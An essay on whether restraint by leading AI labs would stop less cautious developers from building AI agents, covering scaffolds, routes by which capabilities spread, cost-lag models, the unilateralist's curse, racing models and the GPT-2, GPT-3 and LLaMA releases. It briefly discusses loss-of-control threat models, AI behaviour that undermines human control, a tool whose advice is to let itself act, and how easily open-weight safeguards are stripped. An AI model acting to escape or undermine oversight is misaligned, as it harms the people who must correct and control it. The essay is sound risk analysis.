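# Whether less cautious developers will build AI agents if the leading labs hold back

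## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

A tool-like AI system answers, predicts or advises when a person asks, and leaves every action to that person. An AI agent takes a goal from someone, then chooses and carries out a series of actions towards it with little human direction. Many people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are thinking chiefly of agents, and some of them have proposed that developers build very capable tool-like systems but not agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out one such proposal in detail. Its "Scientist AI" would consist of a model of the world that generates theories to explain data, and a question-answering part that uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is.

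An objection to this plan goes back to 2012: a few careful developers cannot settle the matter for everybody else. Set out as numbered premises, it runs:

1. Careful labs could keep their systems tool-like.
2. What those labs make and learn still speeds up AI research.
3. That capacity spreads to other developers.
4. Some of the people who receive it want agents and can build them.
5. An agent that someone builds without care can do damage that others cannot contain.

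Therefore restraint by the careful does not by itself prevent the danger.

Even if this argument is sound, restraint might still delay or reduce the danger. It also doesn't follow that a careful lab may as well build agents itself. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that the careful lab's agents would be safe and would also protect people from everyone else's.

Premise 1 is a supposition, because the leading labs (the few companies whose models are the most capable at a given time) did not hold back. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop at a Georgetown University think tank, describes many major AI companies openly turning their chatbots into agents by the middle of 2024. They did this because users want agents and selling them makes business sense, as *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone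 Builds It website, explains. Every figure on how fast other developers catch up therefore comes from a world in which the leaders had already shown that agents work and that customers will pay for them. Without that demonstration, the others would probably have been slower, but nobody can say by how much.

### Tools, agents and the step between them

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for tool-like AI in 2012, described the difference between a tool and an agent as one line in a program. In the passage that Gwern Branwen quotes in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. A tool then shows the result to its user, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Google previewed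 an agent in May 2024. If a user asked it to return a pair of shoes, it would find the receipt in their email, fill in the return form and schedule a pickup.

Real systems fall along a scale between these two. Toner and colleagues consider a system more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans and adapts for itself, and the more it acts directly instead of recommending actions. A chatbot that suggests code to a human hacker sits low on the scale, while a system that carries out the whole intrusion after one instruction sits high. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Their lowest level is a system that can do a single automated task, and their highest is a system that does every task without oversight or control. According to *Defining AI Agents*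 (2026), a compendium of definitions, nobody operates an agent at the highest level yet.

An *unrestricted agent* is one whose builder has set no effective limits on what it may do and has arranged no supervision. The term describes the builder's choices, not the agent's ability. A clumsy agent can be unrestricted, such as one that a hobbyist leaves running overnight with access to his passwords and no log of its actions, and a very able agent can be closely supervised.

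Turning a tool into an agent may take only a *scaffold*, which is ordinary software that gives a model a goal, carries out the actions it outputs and returns the results, in a loop. If the model outputs a request to open a web page, the scaffold opens the page and pastes its text into the next prompt. Bengio and colleagues concede that bad actors could turn their own Scientist AI into an agent in much the same way, by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, taking the step it describes and reporting what happened. The researchers would rely on technical guardrails, security around the system and law to stop this.

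That concession slightly changes the argument, which can now follow two paths. On the first, a tool-like system helps researchers, their research spreads, and another developer uses it to train an agent from scratch. This path needs premise 2. On the second, shorter path, the tool-like model itself becomes available outside the lab, and whoever has it adds the loop. This requires no new research, so premise 2 is unnecessary.

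The loop is easy to write, but a good agent also needs a good model. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 36% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 82%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them, so it underestimates systems that check their own work. Toner and colleagues saw this kind of failure at their workshop, where they asked an agent to reserve a book at a library branch and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

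Developers raise the success rate mainly by improving the model. One way to do this is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model tries many answers or actions and the training process adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score. For example, a model might write thousands of short programs while a checker runs each one and rewards those that pass their tests. RL can make the model itself better at long chains of action, whereas a scaffold leaves the model unchanged. *Compute* is the computing work needed to train or run a model, measured in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic that chips perform. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a count by which OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

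### The routes of spread

Call developers who reach a capability after the leading labs have shown it *followers*. They can get there by at least six routes:

- Publication of methods: researchers describe a technique in enough detail for others to repeat it.
- Open weights: a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, and anyone with the hardware can run and alter it.
- Hosted access: a provider runs the model on its own servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API).
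- Copying through outputs, or *distillation*: a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, stronger one.
- Theft of weights: an intruder or an insider copies the parameters of a model that its owner meant to keep.
- Research assistance sold as a product: a provider sells a system that helps customers build AI models of their own.

These routes leave the original developer with very different amounts of control. Under hosted access, the provider keeps most of it. If a shop's help page sends customers' questions to a model on a provider's servers, the provider can log the traffic, refuse some requests or close the account. By contrast, when Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, it gave up the means to enforce rules on users later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, says that nobody can recall open weights after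 release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where no one is monitoring. Theft has the same effect, except that at first only the thief benefits. Distillation falls in between. A developer who puts 100,000 questions to a hosted model and trains a smaller one on the answers copies some of the original model's ability without obtaining its weights.

AI developers once learned about each other's methods mainly through publications, but labs now publish less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that improvements in training efficiency now spread mainly through employees who change companies, which is hard to track and even harder to stop.

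Although research assistance comes last in the list, it deserves attention because advocates of tool-like AI present it as a benefit. Bengio and colleagues foresee three main uses for their Scientist AI, one of which is helping researchers build still smarter AI more safely. Steven Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, similarly suggested asking a question-answering system how to design a safe agent. But a system that could answer that could probably also help someone design an agent without regard for safety, unless its provider screens the questions.

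Bengio and colleagues list the likely candidates for building AI agents if the leading labs hold back: companies seeking profit, states seeking military advantage, people who think the risk is negligible, people who want faster progress almost regardless of the consequences, and a few who would be glad to see AI replace humanity. Not all of them need to want agents, because when many parties can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for the rest. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

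Byrnes did not think this ruled out the tool-like plan. He argued that some group will always have a reason to build something more powerful and less safe, so people will eventually have to coordinate on a stopping point, and tools are a better one than agents. A rogue employee could make a well-behaved agent dangerous by deleting its restraints, while making a tool dangerous would take more work. Outside auditors would also at least have a chance of verifying compliance with a rule that AI may only put pixels on a screen. Even then, he thought the technical barrier was probably not that high, and in 2022 he added a note to the post saying that it no longer reflected his thinking. Scaffolds are evidence against a high barrier. The first language-model agents had little practical use, but Toner and colleagues took them to suggest that the gap between generating text and taking actions may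 be much smaller than people had assumed. The rule about pixels does not depend on the barrier, though somebody would still have to enforce it everywhere.

The usual remedies act on different links in this chain. A usage policy binds customers with hosted access but does little to restrain someone who runs the weights at home. Limits on open weights close one of the six routes. Controls on chip sales affect the ability to train and run agents but not the desire for them, which coordination between companies or states has to address.

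### Whether, when and how capable

The remark that somebody will build agents anyway tends to combine three separate claims. The first is that agents will exist whatever cautious developers do. The second is about the *lag*, the time between a capability first appearing at a leading lab and appearing in a follower's model. The third is about how capable the followers' agents will be, both in absolute terms and relative to whatever the leaders have by then. A person can be sure of the first claim and have no idea about the other two.

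Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model that keeps them apart. A developer spends $i$ dollars on training. A function $f_h$ turns dollars into computing operations, and a function $f_a$ turns operations into performance $p$, so that

$$p = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

Both functions improve with time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. A given capability appears once $p$ passes some threshold. As the price of reaching that threshold falls, developers with smaller budgets reach it one after another (the access effect). But every budget, including the largest, also buys more performance than before, so the leaders have usually reached higher performance by the time the others get to the threshold (the performance effect).

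In the model, if the price of a capability halves every $h$ months, a follower with $1/k$ of the leader's budget waits roughly $h \log_2 k$ months. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021, so the price halved about every six months. At that pace, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the same capability about 20 months after the leader, and one with a hundredth would take about three and a half years.

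These numbers come from image recognition and rest on the assumptions that budgets stay fixed, everyone uses the same algorithms and followers train everything themselves. The lag would be longer if leaders spent more each year and kept their methods secret, and shorter if followers used released, copied or stolen models. The second effect seems to be larger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawn from a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Access to other developers' models probably explains part of why this lag is shorter than the earlier numbers imply, though some followers are also rich, and language models may be getting cheaper faster than image classifiers did.

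The capability of a follower's agent matters most for premise 5, the claim that others could not contain the damage. The extreme case is loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". This covers two very different outcomes, because people can still act if recovery is extremely costly but possible. On evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario. That judgement is becoming outdated, as by July 2026 the *2026 Singapore Consensus* was treating behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem in safety testing and as an early warning.

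An agent can also cause damage faster than people can contain it while doing exactly what its builder asked. Whether a lead helps then depends on the field. In computer security, the leaders' better models might find and fix a weakness before a follower's weaker agent exploits it. In biology, Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a somewhat worse one. In that case, once the follower's agent is good enough, it matters little how far behind the follower is.

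Defenders who limit their AI to tool-like use are also slowed by human review. If a person's checking takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed, a limit that Branwen illustrates with high-frequency trading. A careful lab might have the better model and still lose to an agent that acts without human review.

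## 2012–2019: from tool AI to the unilateralist's curse

The objection came out of an argument about where to donate. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. The institute expected such an AI to pursue some goal with more power than humanity could resist, so it wanted to work out in advance a goal that would be good for people. Karnofsky thought this plan made a catastrophe more likely. Even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the institute's theory, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred to build AI without the part of the program that acts.

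### The first exchange

Karnofsky had sketched such a program a year earlier, in a dialogue with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (GiveWell, 2011). The program turns a user's request into a scoring rule and ends by showing the user the best-scoring action. Karnofsky expected future AI to work this way by default, since practically all existing software could, and he saw no reason why such a program would try to deceive anyone.

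Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun rival teams. He did not deny it, but answered that a programmer greedy enough to release an untested agent would also ignore the institute's safety theory, because using it would slow the project down. He said the world would need security measures to stop such people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the institute, whose theory would be useless to someone who didn't care about it. It is a much weaker defense of the tool-like plan, which now depends on security measures that Karnofsky did not describe.

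Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied later in 2012, mostly on whether the tool would be safe. A program that reports its best plan also has to choose how to explain it, and that choice can cause harm even if the program has no ill will. One reader gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program tells him he will certainly die of it soon, he kills himself in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. This answer would score very well under a rule that rewards cheap cures and accurate predictions.

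Yudkowsky made only a few remarks on whether others would build agents, but they anticipated much of what followed. He disputed that software's natural role is to give advice. A computer reallocates memory without human approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People mostly notice the programs that communicate with them. In other programs, designers leave out human advice whenever its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

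Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, put the objection most plainly when he wrote that even if a safe tool were possible, "somebody would soon build an agent AI anyway". In a 2015 survey of proposals for handling AI risk, he and Roman Yampolskiy gave reasons why the owners of a question-answering AI might turn it into an agent. Financial markets reward speed. Armed forces were moving from having humans approve each use of a weapon to having them only supervise it. Someone about to die, or to lose a war, might gamble on a dangerous AI, which is rational for someone who cares mainly about their own survival. Some designers might also release an AI because they think an advanced mind deserves its freedom. Only the first reason has much to do with profit, so a cautious market would not remove the others.

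Not everyone agreed that someone would build agents anyway. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread from 2012, one reader compared restraint about agents to asking scientists before the atomic age to work on something less destructive than the bomb. Another replied that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, a design meant to spread as much fallout as possible. That reader granted, however, that such weapons take massive infrastructure and political will, while an agent might take only know-how once computers are powerful enough. The first reader added that a bomb able to destroy the planet would benefit nobody, whereas AI seems to promise almost everything. Both differences make the cobalt bomb a poor precedent for agents.

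People who agreed that somebody would build an agent drew very different conclusions. The institute's supporters concluded that a careful team had to build a benevolent agent first and let it stop the others. Karnofsky wanted security measures, and according to Sotala and Yampolskiy he also suggested that the first team with a tool could use it to become powerful enough to prevent rival AIs. Yudkowsky later wrote, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, that in the best case a very few actors would have human-level AI to themselves for between three months and two years, and that one of them would have to do something in that time to keep everyone else from destroying the world. All of these plans require the leader to restrain other people, and differ only in the means it would use.

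### Why agents might beat tools

Gwern Branwen stated the objection most fully in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He made two independent arguments, an economic one about what people will pay for and a technical one about what makes an AI intelligent.

The economic argument is that buyers want results and accept advice only as a substitute. A driver wants to reach his destination, but a route planner can only offer directions. A person who has to approve a machine's decisions slows it down and eventually becomes the least reliable part of the process. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested, but they still added a good deal to the team's strength. From about 2007,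 teams increasingly won because their program could exploit a mistake by the opposing human, sometimes one as trivial as a misclick.

Chess is a favourable case for this argument because the rules are fixed and everybody soon learns who won. A hospital may want a doctor's signature on a treatment even if the doctor no longer improves the decision, since somebody has to answer for it. Branwen allows for such cases and expects regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents in some fields, though he thinks the pressure towards them will never go away. He also thinks people's preferences differ enough that some will choose agents whatever the market does.

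The technical argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the load at which a beam breaks, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. If it is given test results at random loads, it needs roughly 1,000 of them. If it can choose each load, it can start in the middle, discard half the range after every test, and finish after about 10 tests. In general, to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the passive learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ results and the active one on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Branwen cites this as a known result for a toy problem, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a large-scale case. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became better than any human by playing against itself.

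Branwen adds a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act and just answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can do and sometimes more. The proof assumes the agent has had enough training to learn when acting doesn't help. Branwen also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power.

The technical argument is a weaker objection to the tool-like plan than the economic one. Choosing the next test or practice game is an action, but it happens during training, and the finished program can still be limited to answering questions. AlphaGo, for example, is a tool if a person places the stones. A careful developer could let a system act freely in simulations during training and still sell only its advice. The system would miss what it could learn by acting in the real world, which may matter a lot for running a business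 but little for proving theorems.

Language models later complicated the argument. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, became capable just by learning to predict text from a fixed collection, without the kind of agency that Branwen had thought so useful. But in a later note to his essay, he remarked on how well it could imitate agents. If a model that merely predicts text can also predict what an agent would do next, a scaffold may be enough to turn it into one. This weakens the claim that tools will be less intelligent than agents, but strengthens the claim that people can readily convert them.

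*Tools want to become agents*, a short post that grew out of a discussion with the researcher Daniel Dewey, describes another way a tool AI could become an agent. Suppose a user asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources he has. The AI is one of those resources, and may be by far the most effective, so the best plan will often be to let it do the work. Careful and careless users would get the same advice, though either could refuse it.

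### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged the economic argument in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he expected superhuman ability to arrive as many separate services, each turning inputs into outputs within one field. One might translate, another design circuits and a third check the circuits for faults. On this view, a company that wants a bridge designed does not need an AI with its own goals, because a set of specialised services can design it. Several services could assist with AI research, but human researchers would still apply their insights and build the next system. At the time, Drexler could still regard fully automating AI research as an eccentric project that would be nobody's first choice.

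According to Slate Star Codex, however, Drexler assumed that someone would eventually go beyond services and build a general, self-improving agent. He thought that by then very capable services could help protect the world from it. He therefore relied on defenders being well ahead when such an agent arrived, rather than on preventing agents altogether. This works if the lag is long and defence is not much harder than attack, but it works badly in situations like the toxin case, where a somewhat worse model is good enough to do the harm.

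In a later post, Drexler wrote that the importance of worries about agents "is assumed, not debated". *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes this line and extends the worry, arguing that anyone who knows how to build an AI that reliably follows instructions can probably use the same methods to build a harmful agent, whether or not tools are among its components. The post concludes that this danger exists nearly everywhere, so it is hardly a reason to abandon any one kind of safety research.

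### The unilateralist's curse

So far the argument has relied on somebody being greedier, more desperate or more reckless than the rest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a 2016 paper by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, showed that it also holds when people all want the same thing but make mistakes. In a typical case, ten biologists have sequenced the smallpox virus. Publishing the sequence would help vaccine makers and might help terrorists. Nine of the biologists think publication would do more harm than good, but the tenth disagrees and can publish alone.

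The general argument goes like this:

1. There are $N$ people, and any one of them can carry out the action without the others' consent.
2. They all care only about the common good, so the action has a single true value $V$ for all of them, with doing nothing counted as 0.
3. Nobody knows $V$. Person $i$ estimates it as $V + d_i$, where $d_i$ is an error. The errors are independent and come from a distribution whose cumulative function is $F$, so that $F(x)$ is the probability of an error no greater than $x$.
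4. Each person acts if their estimate is above 0, which means that their error exceeds $-V$. The probability of this is $1 - F(-V)$.
5. The action fails to happen only if all $N$ errors stay at or below $-V$. So the probability that somebody acts is

$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N.$$

As long as each person has some chance of misjudging a harmful action as a good one, $P$ approaches certainty as $N$ grows.

If an action has a true value of −1 and each judge's error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a judge who acts whenever their estimate is positive will act with probability 15.9%. The probability that at least one judge acts is 58% with 5 judges, 82% with 10 and 97% with 20. Judges in the larger groups are just as accurate, but there are more chances for one of them to make a large error. Those who act estimate the value at about +0.5 on average, when it is actually −1. Applied to AI, this suggests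 that whoever goes ahead and builds an agent will tend to underestimate its dangers, and so may also spend too little on restraining it.

The curse is weaker for actions that are obviously terrible. If the true value is −3 and the errors are the same size as before, each judge acts with probability 0.13%, and the chance that at least one of 20 judges acts is less than 3%. With 1,000 judges, that chance rises to 74%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the ability to build a dangerous agent stays with a few companies or spreads to thousands of people.

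As a remedy, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed a *principle of conformity*: each person should become less willing to act alone, by about enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. They described three ways to do this. The members of the group can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can raise their own threshold for acting, much as a bidder at an auction offers less than his own estimate because winning suggests that he has overestimated. Or they can defer to a vote, an institution or a shared norm. With 5 judges in the example above, a majority vote would approve the harmful action 3% of the time, compared with 58% when any one judge can act alone.

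Deferring to a consensus can also block good actions. Galileo's contemporaries largely rejected his views, and founders of successful companies have often ignored what everyone else thought. By the same arithmetic, if the true value of an action is +1, a majority of 5 approves it 97% of the time. If all 5 must agree, they approve it only 42% of the time, because one mistaken member can veto it, which is the curse in reverse. But these figures assume independent errors. When most people share the same mistake, as they did in Galileo's case, a vote only confirms it. Groups may also be too timid already, because people who act alone face social pressure. If so, telling them to conform even more would make matters worse.

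### Races to build first

The curse would disappear if everyone knew the true value of the action, but a race would not. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first appeared in 2013 and models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Team $i$ has an ability $c_i$ and chooses a level of precaution $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c_i - s_i$ finishes first. Its AI is then safe with probability $s_i$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

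A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and $1 - e$ if another team wins safely, where $e$ measures the enmity between the teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's abilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader takes precautions $s$, the second team can overtake it only by going slightly below $s - \Delta$. Overtaking is then worth just under $s - \Delta$ to the second team, while staying behind is worth $s(1 - e)$. It will overtake if the first quantity is larger, which happens when $s$ is greater than $\Delta/e$. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore afford precautions of at most

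$$s = \Delta / e,$$

or full precautions if $\Delta$ is at least $e$. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader takes half the possible precautions and accepts a 50% chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the chance is 80%. Extra teams make this worse because they shrink the lead. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a tenth with nine.

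Each team in this model knows exactly how risky its AI is, but cuts precautions because it bears only part of the harm and would gain the whole prize. Remedies for the unilateralist's curse may therefore fail here. Sharing information helps people who have made honest mistakes, but these teams aren't mistaken about the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, to their surprise, that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's abilities, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to hurry. Racing teams need an agreement they can check, less to gain from winning, or a leader with a large enough lead.

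### Which model describes agent-building

For companies, the race is the better description. A company that believes agents are somewhat dangerous loses revenue to its rivals if it refuses to sell them, while the total danger falls only by its own share. A few months' delay could decide whether it makes a profit or goes out of business. A military that expects its opponent to field agents is in much the same position. The leading labs' decision to build agents also fits a race, which puts pressure on careful developers as well as careless ones.

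Still, the race model assumes that the first team wins everything and the others get nothing of their own. So far, several companies have been able to sell agents at once, so a company that comes second loses less than the model implies.

The unilateralist's curse applies to people with little private stake in the outcome, such as a researcher who publishes a method because he thinks it will do more good than harm. Someone who would be glad to see AI replace humanity is a different case, because he isn't making a mistake that his colleagues could correct.

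Many developers may be neither mistaken nor trapped in a race. They may think a catastrophe is unlikely, or value earlier cures and higher incomes enough to accept the risk. They are hard to tell apart from developers who feel trapped, since both build agents. But a company that feels trapped should welcome a rule that slows everybody down equally, while one that thinks the benefits are worth the risk should oppose it. The rules a company asks governments for are therefore better evidence of its motives than what it says about danger, although it may ask for rules it knows nobody will pass.

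The numbers in the curse model need some correction before they can apply to agents, because developers' errors are not independent. Developers read the same papers, train on similar data and hire each other's staff. If half of the variance in each developer's error comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one acts falls from 82% to 54% with 10 developers, and from 97% to 65% with 20. Correlation also makes developers more likely to be right or wrong together, without improving their judgment overall, and if they are all wrong, there may be nobody to object.

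Cost also reduces the danger temporarily. Publishing a genome takes a few minutes, while training a capable agent from scratch takes money, chips and skilled staff. Suppose that only one in ten of those who want to act can afford to. Each of the 20 judges then has a 1.6% chance of acting, and the chance that at least one does falls from 97% to 27%. But costs fall, and people who start from another developer's model avoid most of them, so this protection weakens as more people become able to build agents.

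The smallpox example also misleads because publication is a single, irreversible step. The first agent built carelessly may be too weak to do much harm, and others can then study its failures, reconsider building the next one and prepare defences of the kind Drexler had in mind. This makes early unilateral action less alarming than the formula suggests. But there is less reason for reassurance if people mistake a clumsy agent's harmlessness for strong evidence that a much more capable one would be safe.

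The formula also can't be used to determine whether building agents is a mistake, because the value of the action is one of its inputs. The judges' willingness to act alone is a curse only if that value is negative. An agent that automates drug research could save many lives, and a consensus against agents could delay it for years. People who expect agents to do more good than harm can accept all of Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's argument and still be glad that no single cautious group can stop agents from being built.

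## 2019–2023: models held back, and how soon others matched them

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would misuse the larger ones. Over the next four years, several developers tried to keep models, or at least their weights, from the public. None of these models was an agent, and their developers had already announced them, so these cases show only how long a developer can keep a capability to itself once others know it exists.

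### GPT-2

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained four versions, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the company worried people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the second version in May 2019, the third in August and the largest in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes this staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

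Two master's students at Brown University built a model comparable to GPT-2 before the nine months were over. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how they did it with no earlier experience in language modelling. OpenAI had published its method but not its training text, and had given few details of how it cleaned that text. The students gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, removed duplicates and short documents, and adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another lab. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most test sets. They published its weights between OpenAI's August and November releases.

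Training cost about 50,000 dollars at cloud prices, and Google donated the computing time. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, later put the cost of training the original at about 43,000 dollars (reproduced in Willison, 2026). So the students did not find a cheaper way to train the model, but they were spared the work of finding out that the method was worth paying for.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His restraint made little difference once the Brown group had published. The Brown group did not want to cause harm either, but argued that many others could do the same work and that large language models were the best available way to detect machine-written text. Much as in the smallpox case, people with similar aims reached different judgments, and the more optimistic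 judgment prevailed.

Replicating the model still took know-how. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy complains at length about confusing documentation and error messages in Google's software. But Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer an option, because motivated people could replicate the results whether or not OpenAI released the model. They had found minimal evidence of misuse, though they could not rule out secret work by states or sophisticated criminals. Others had released larger models since August, but OpenAI finished its schedule anyway to give future developers a full test case (OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*). The delay gave four outside research groups time to study the model, but before it ended it had stopped preventing others from getting a comparable one.

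### GPT-3 and structured access

OpenAI kept much firmer control of GPT-3 than of GPT-2. From June 2020 it offered the model only through hosted access, at first to a limited group of testers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes a statement in which the company promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or radicalization. OpenAI called hosted access "inherently safer" than open release, after which nobody can adjust access if a harmful use turns up. It also said that selling access, which it had not done with GPT-2, would help pay for its work.

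GPT-3 was also much harder to match. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing alone cost at least 4.6 million dollars, roughly a hundred times as much as for GPT-2. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy helped to found, published open models of 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, 6 billion in June 2021 and 20 billion in February 2022, all far smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A company with money could move faster, and the Israeli firm AI21 was selling access to a model slightly larger than GPT-3 by August 2021. Meta offered researchers a model of GPT-3's size in May 2022. BLOOM, an openly downloadable model of the same size, followed in July, built by about a thousand researchers on a French public supercomputer. A model as large as GPT-3 was not necessarily as good, so the true lag may have been longer than these dates suggest.

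Two years after GPT-3, Mosaic claimed that it could match the model's performance for a tenth of the cost, which implies that the cost fell a little more than threefold each year.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) generalized OpenAI's practice, proposing that developers should let people use an AI system without handing over the software. The developer has to restrict what users do with the system and stop them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought cloud services met both requirements best, since the user never holds a copy.

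Structured access therefore protects only one model. It lets OpenAI deny a spammer access to GPT-3, but it doesn't stop AI21 or BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, from training their own models.

### Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

Giving weights only to selected people is a weaker restriction, because any of them can leak the weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before a planned release of the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

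Meta had a similar experience with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, which it announced on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and within two weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta had reported in its LLaMA paper that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests after about 135,000 chip-hours of training. People who downloaded the leaked copy avoided that training cost, which was about 270,000 dollars at an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, or one seventeenth of the estimate for GPT-3.

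The unilateralist's curse also applies here. If 1,000 people receive the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of passing them on, the chance of a leak is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Screening applicants lowers the risk from each recipient, but a developer who wants many researchers to study a model still has to share the weights with many people.

In each case, withholding the model delayed other developers but did not stop them. The length of the delay depended on money and know-how. Matching GPT-2 took $50,000 and mostly published methods, and the students did it in about half a year. Matching GPT-3 took millions of dollars and engineers who could keep hundreds of chips working together, so a well-funded company needed about 14 months and an open equivalent took about two years. Copying leaked weights takes neither money nor skill, and Meta's restriction lasted about a week.

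### Why followers arrive while leaders move on

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects, access and performance, that explain why a follower can match an old model without catching up. They imagine three kinds of developer: large investors who push the frontier, secondary firms with substantial but smaller budgets, and individuals or academic groups.

Suppose the large investor has a budget of $100 million, the secondary firm $10 million and the individual $1 million, and the cost of a given capability falls sixfold each year. If the large investor can only just afford the capability today, the secondary firm can afford it after about 1.3 years and the individual after about 2.6. By then, the large investor can use the same $100 million to buy training that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

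Leaders' budgets have also grown, and leaders keep some of their improvements secret, both of which widen the gap with other developers. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to 100 million dollars in 2023, more than 20 times the estimate for GPT-3. The gap narrows when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing from further progress on that task. An agent that can already carry out a harmful task reliably may be near the ceiling for that task, even if its developer is far behind the leaders in general.

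Pilz and colleagues also apply the model to a case where the leading developers correctly recognise that an AI system is uncontrollable and decline to deploy it. As efficiency improved, more and more people would still become able to build such a system. A joint pause would work best while only a few developers have that ability, and a long one might need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute. The gap between the leaders and other developers could even shrink in the meantime if the leaders spend their effort on safety and the others do not.

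### How fast the cost falls

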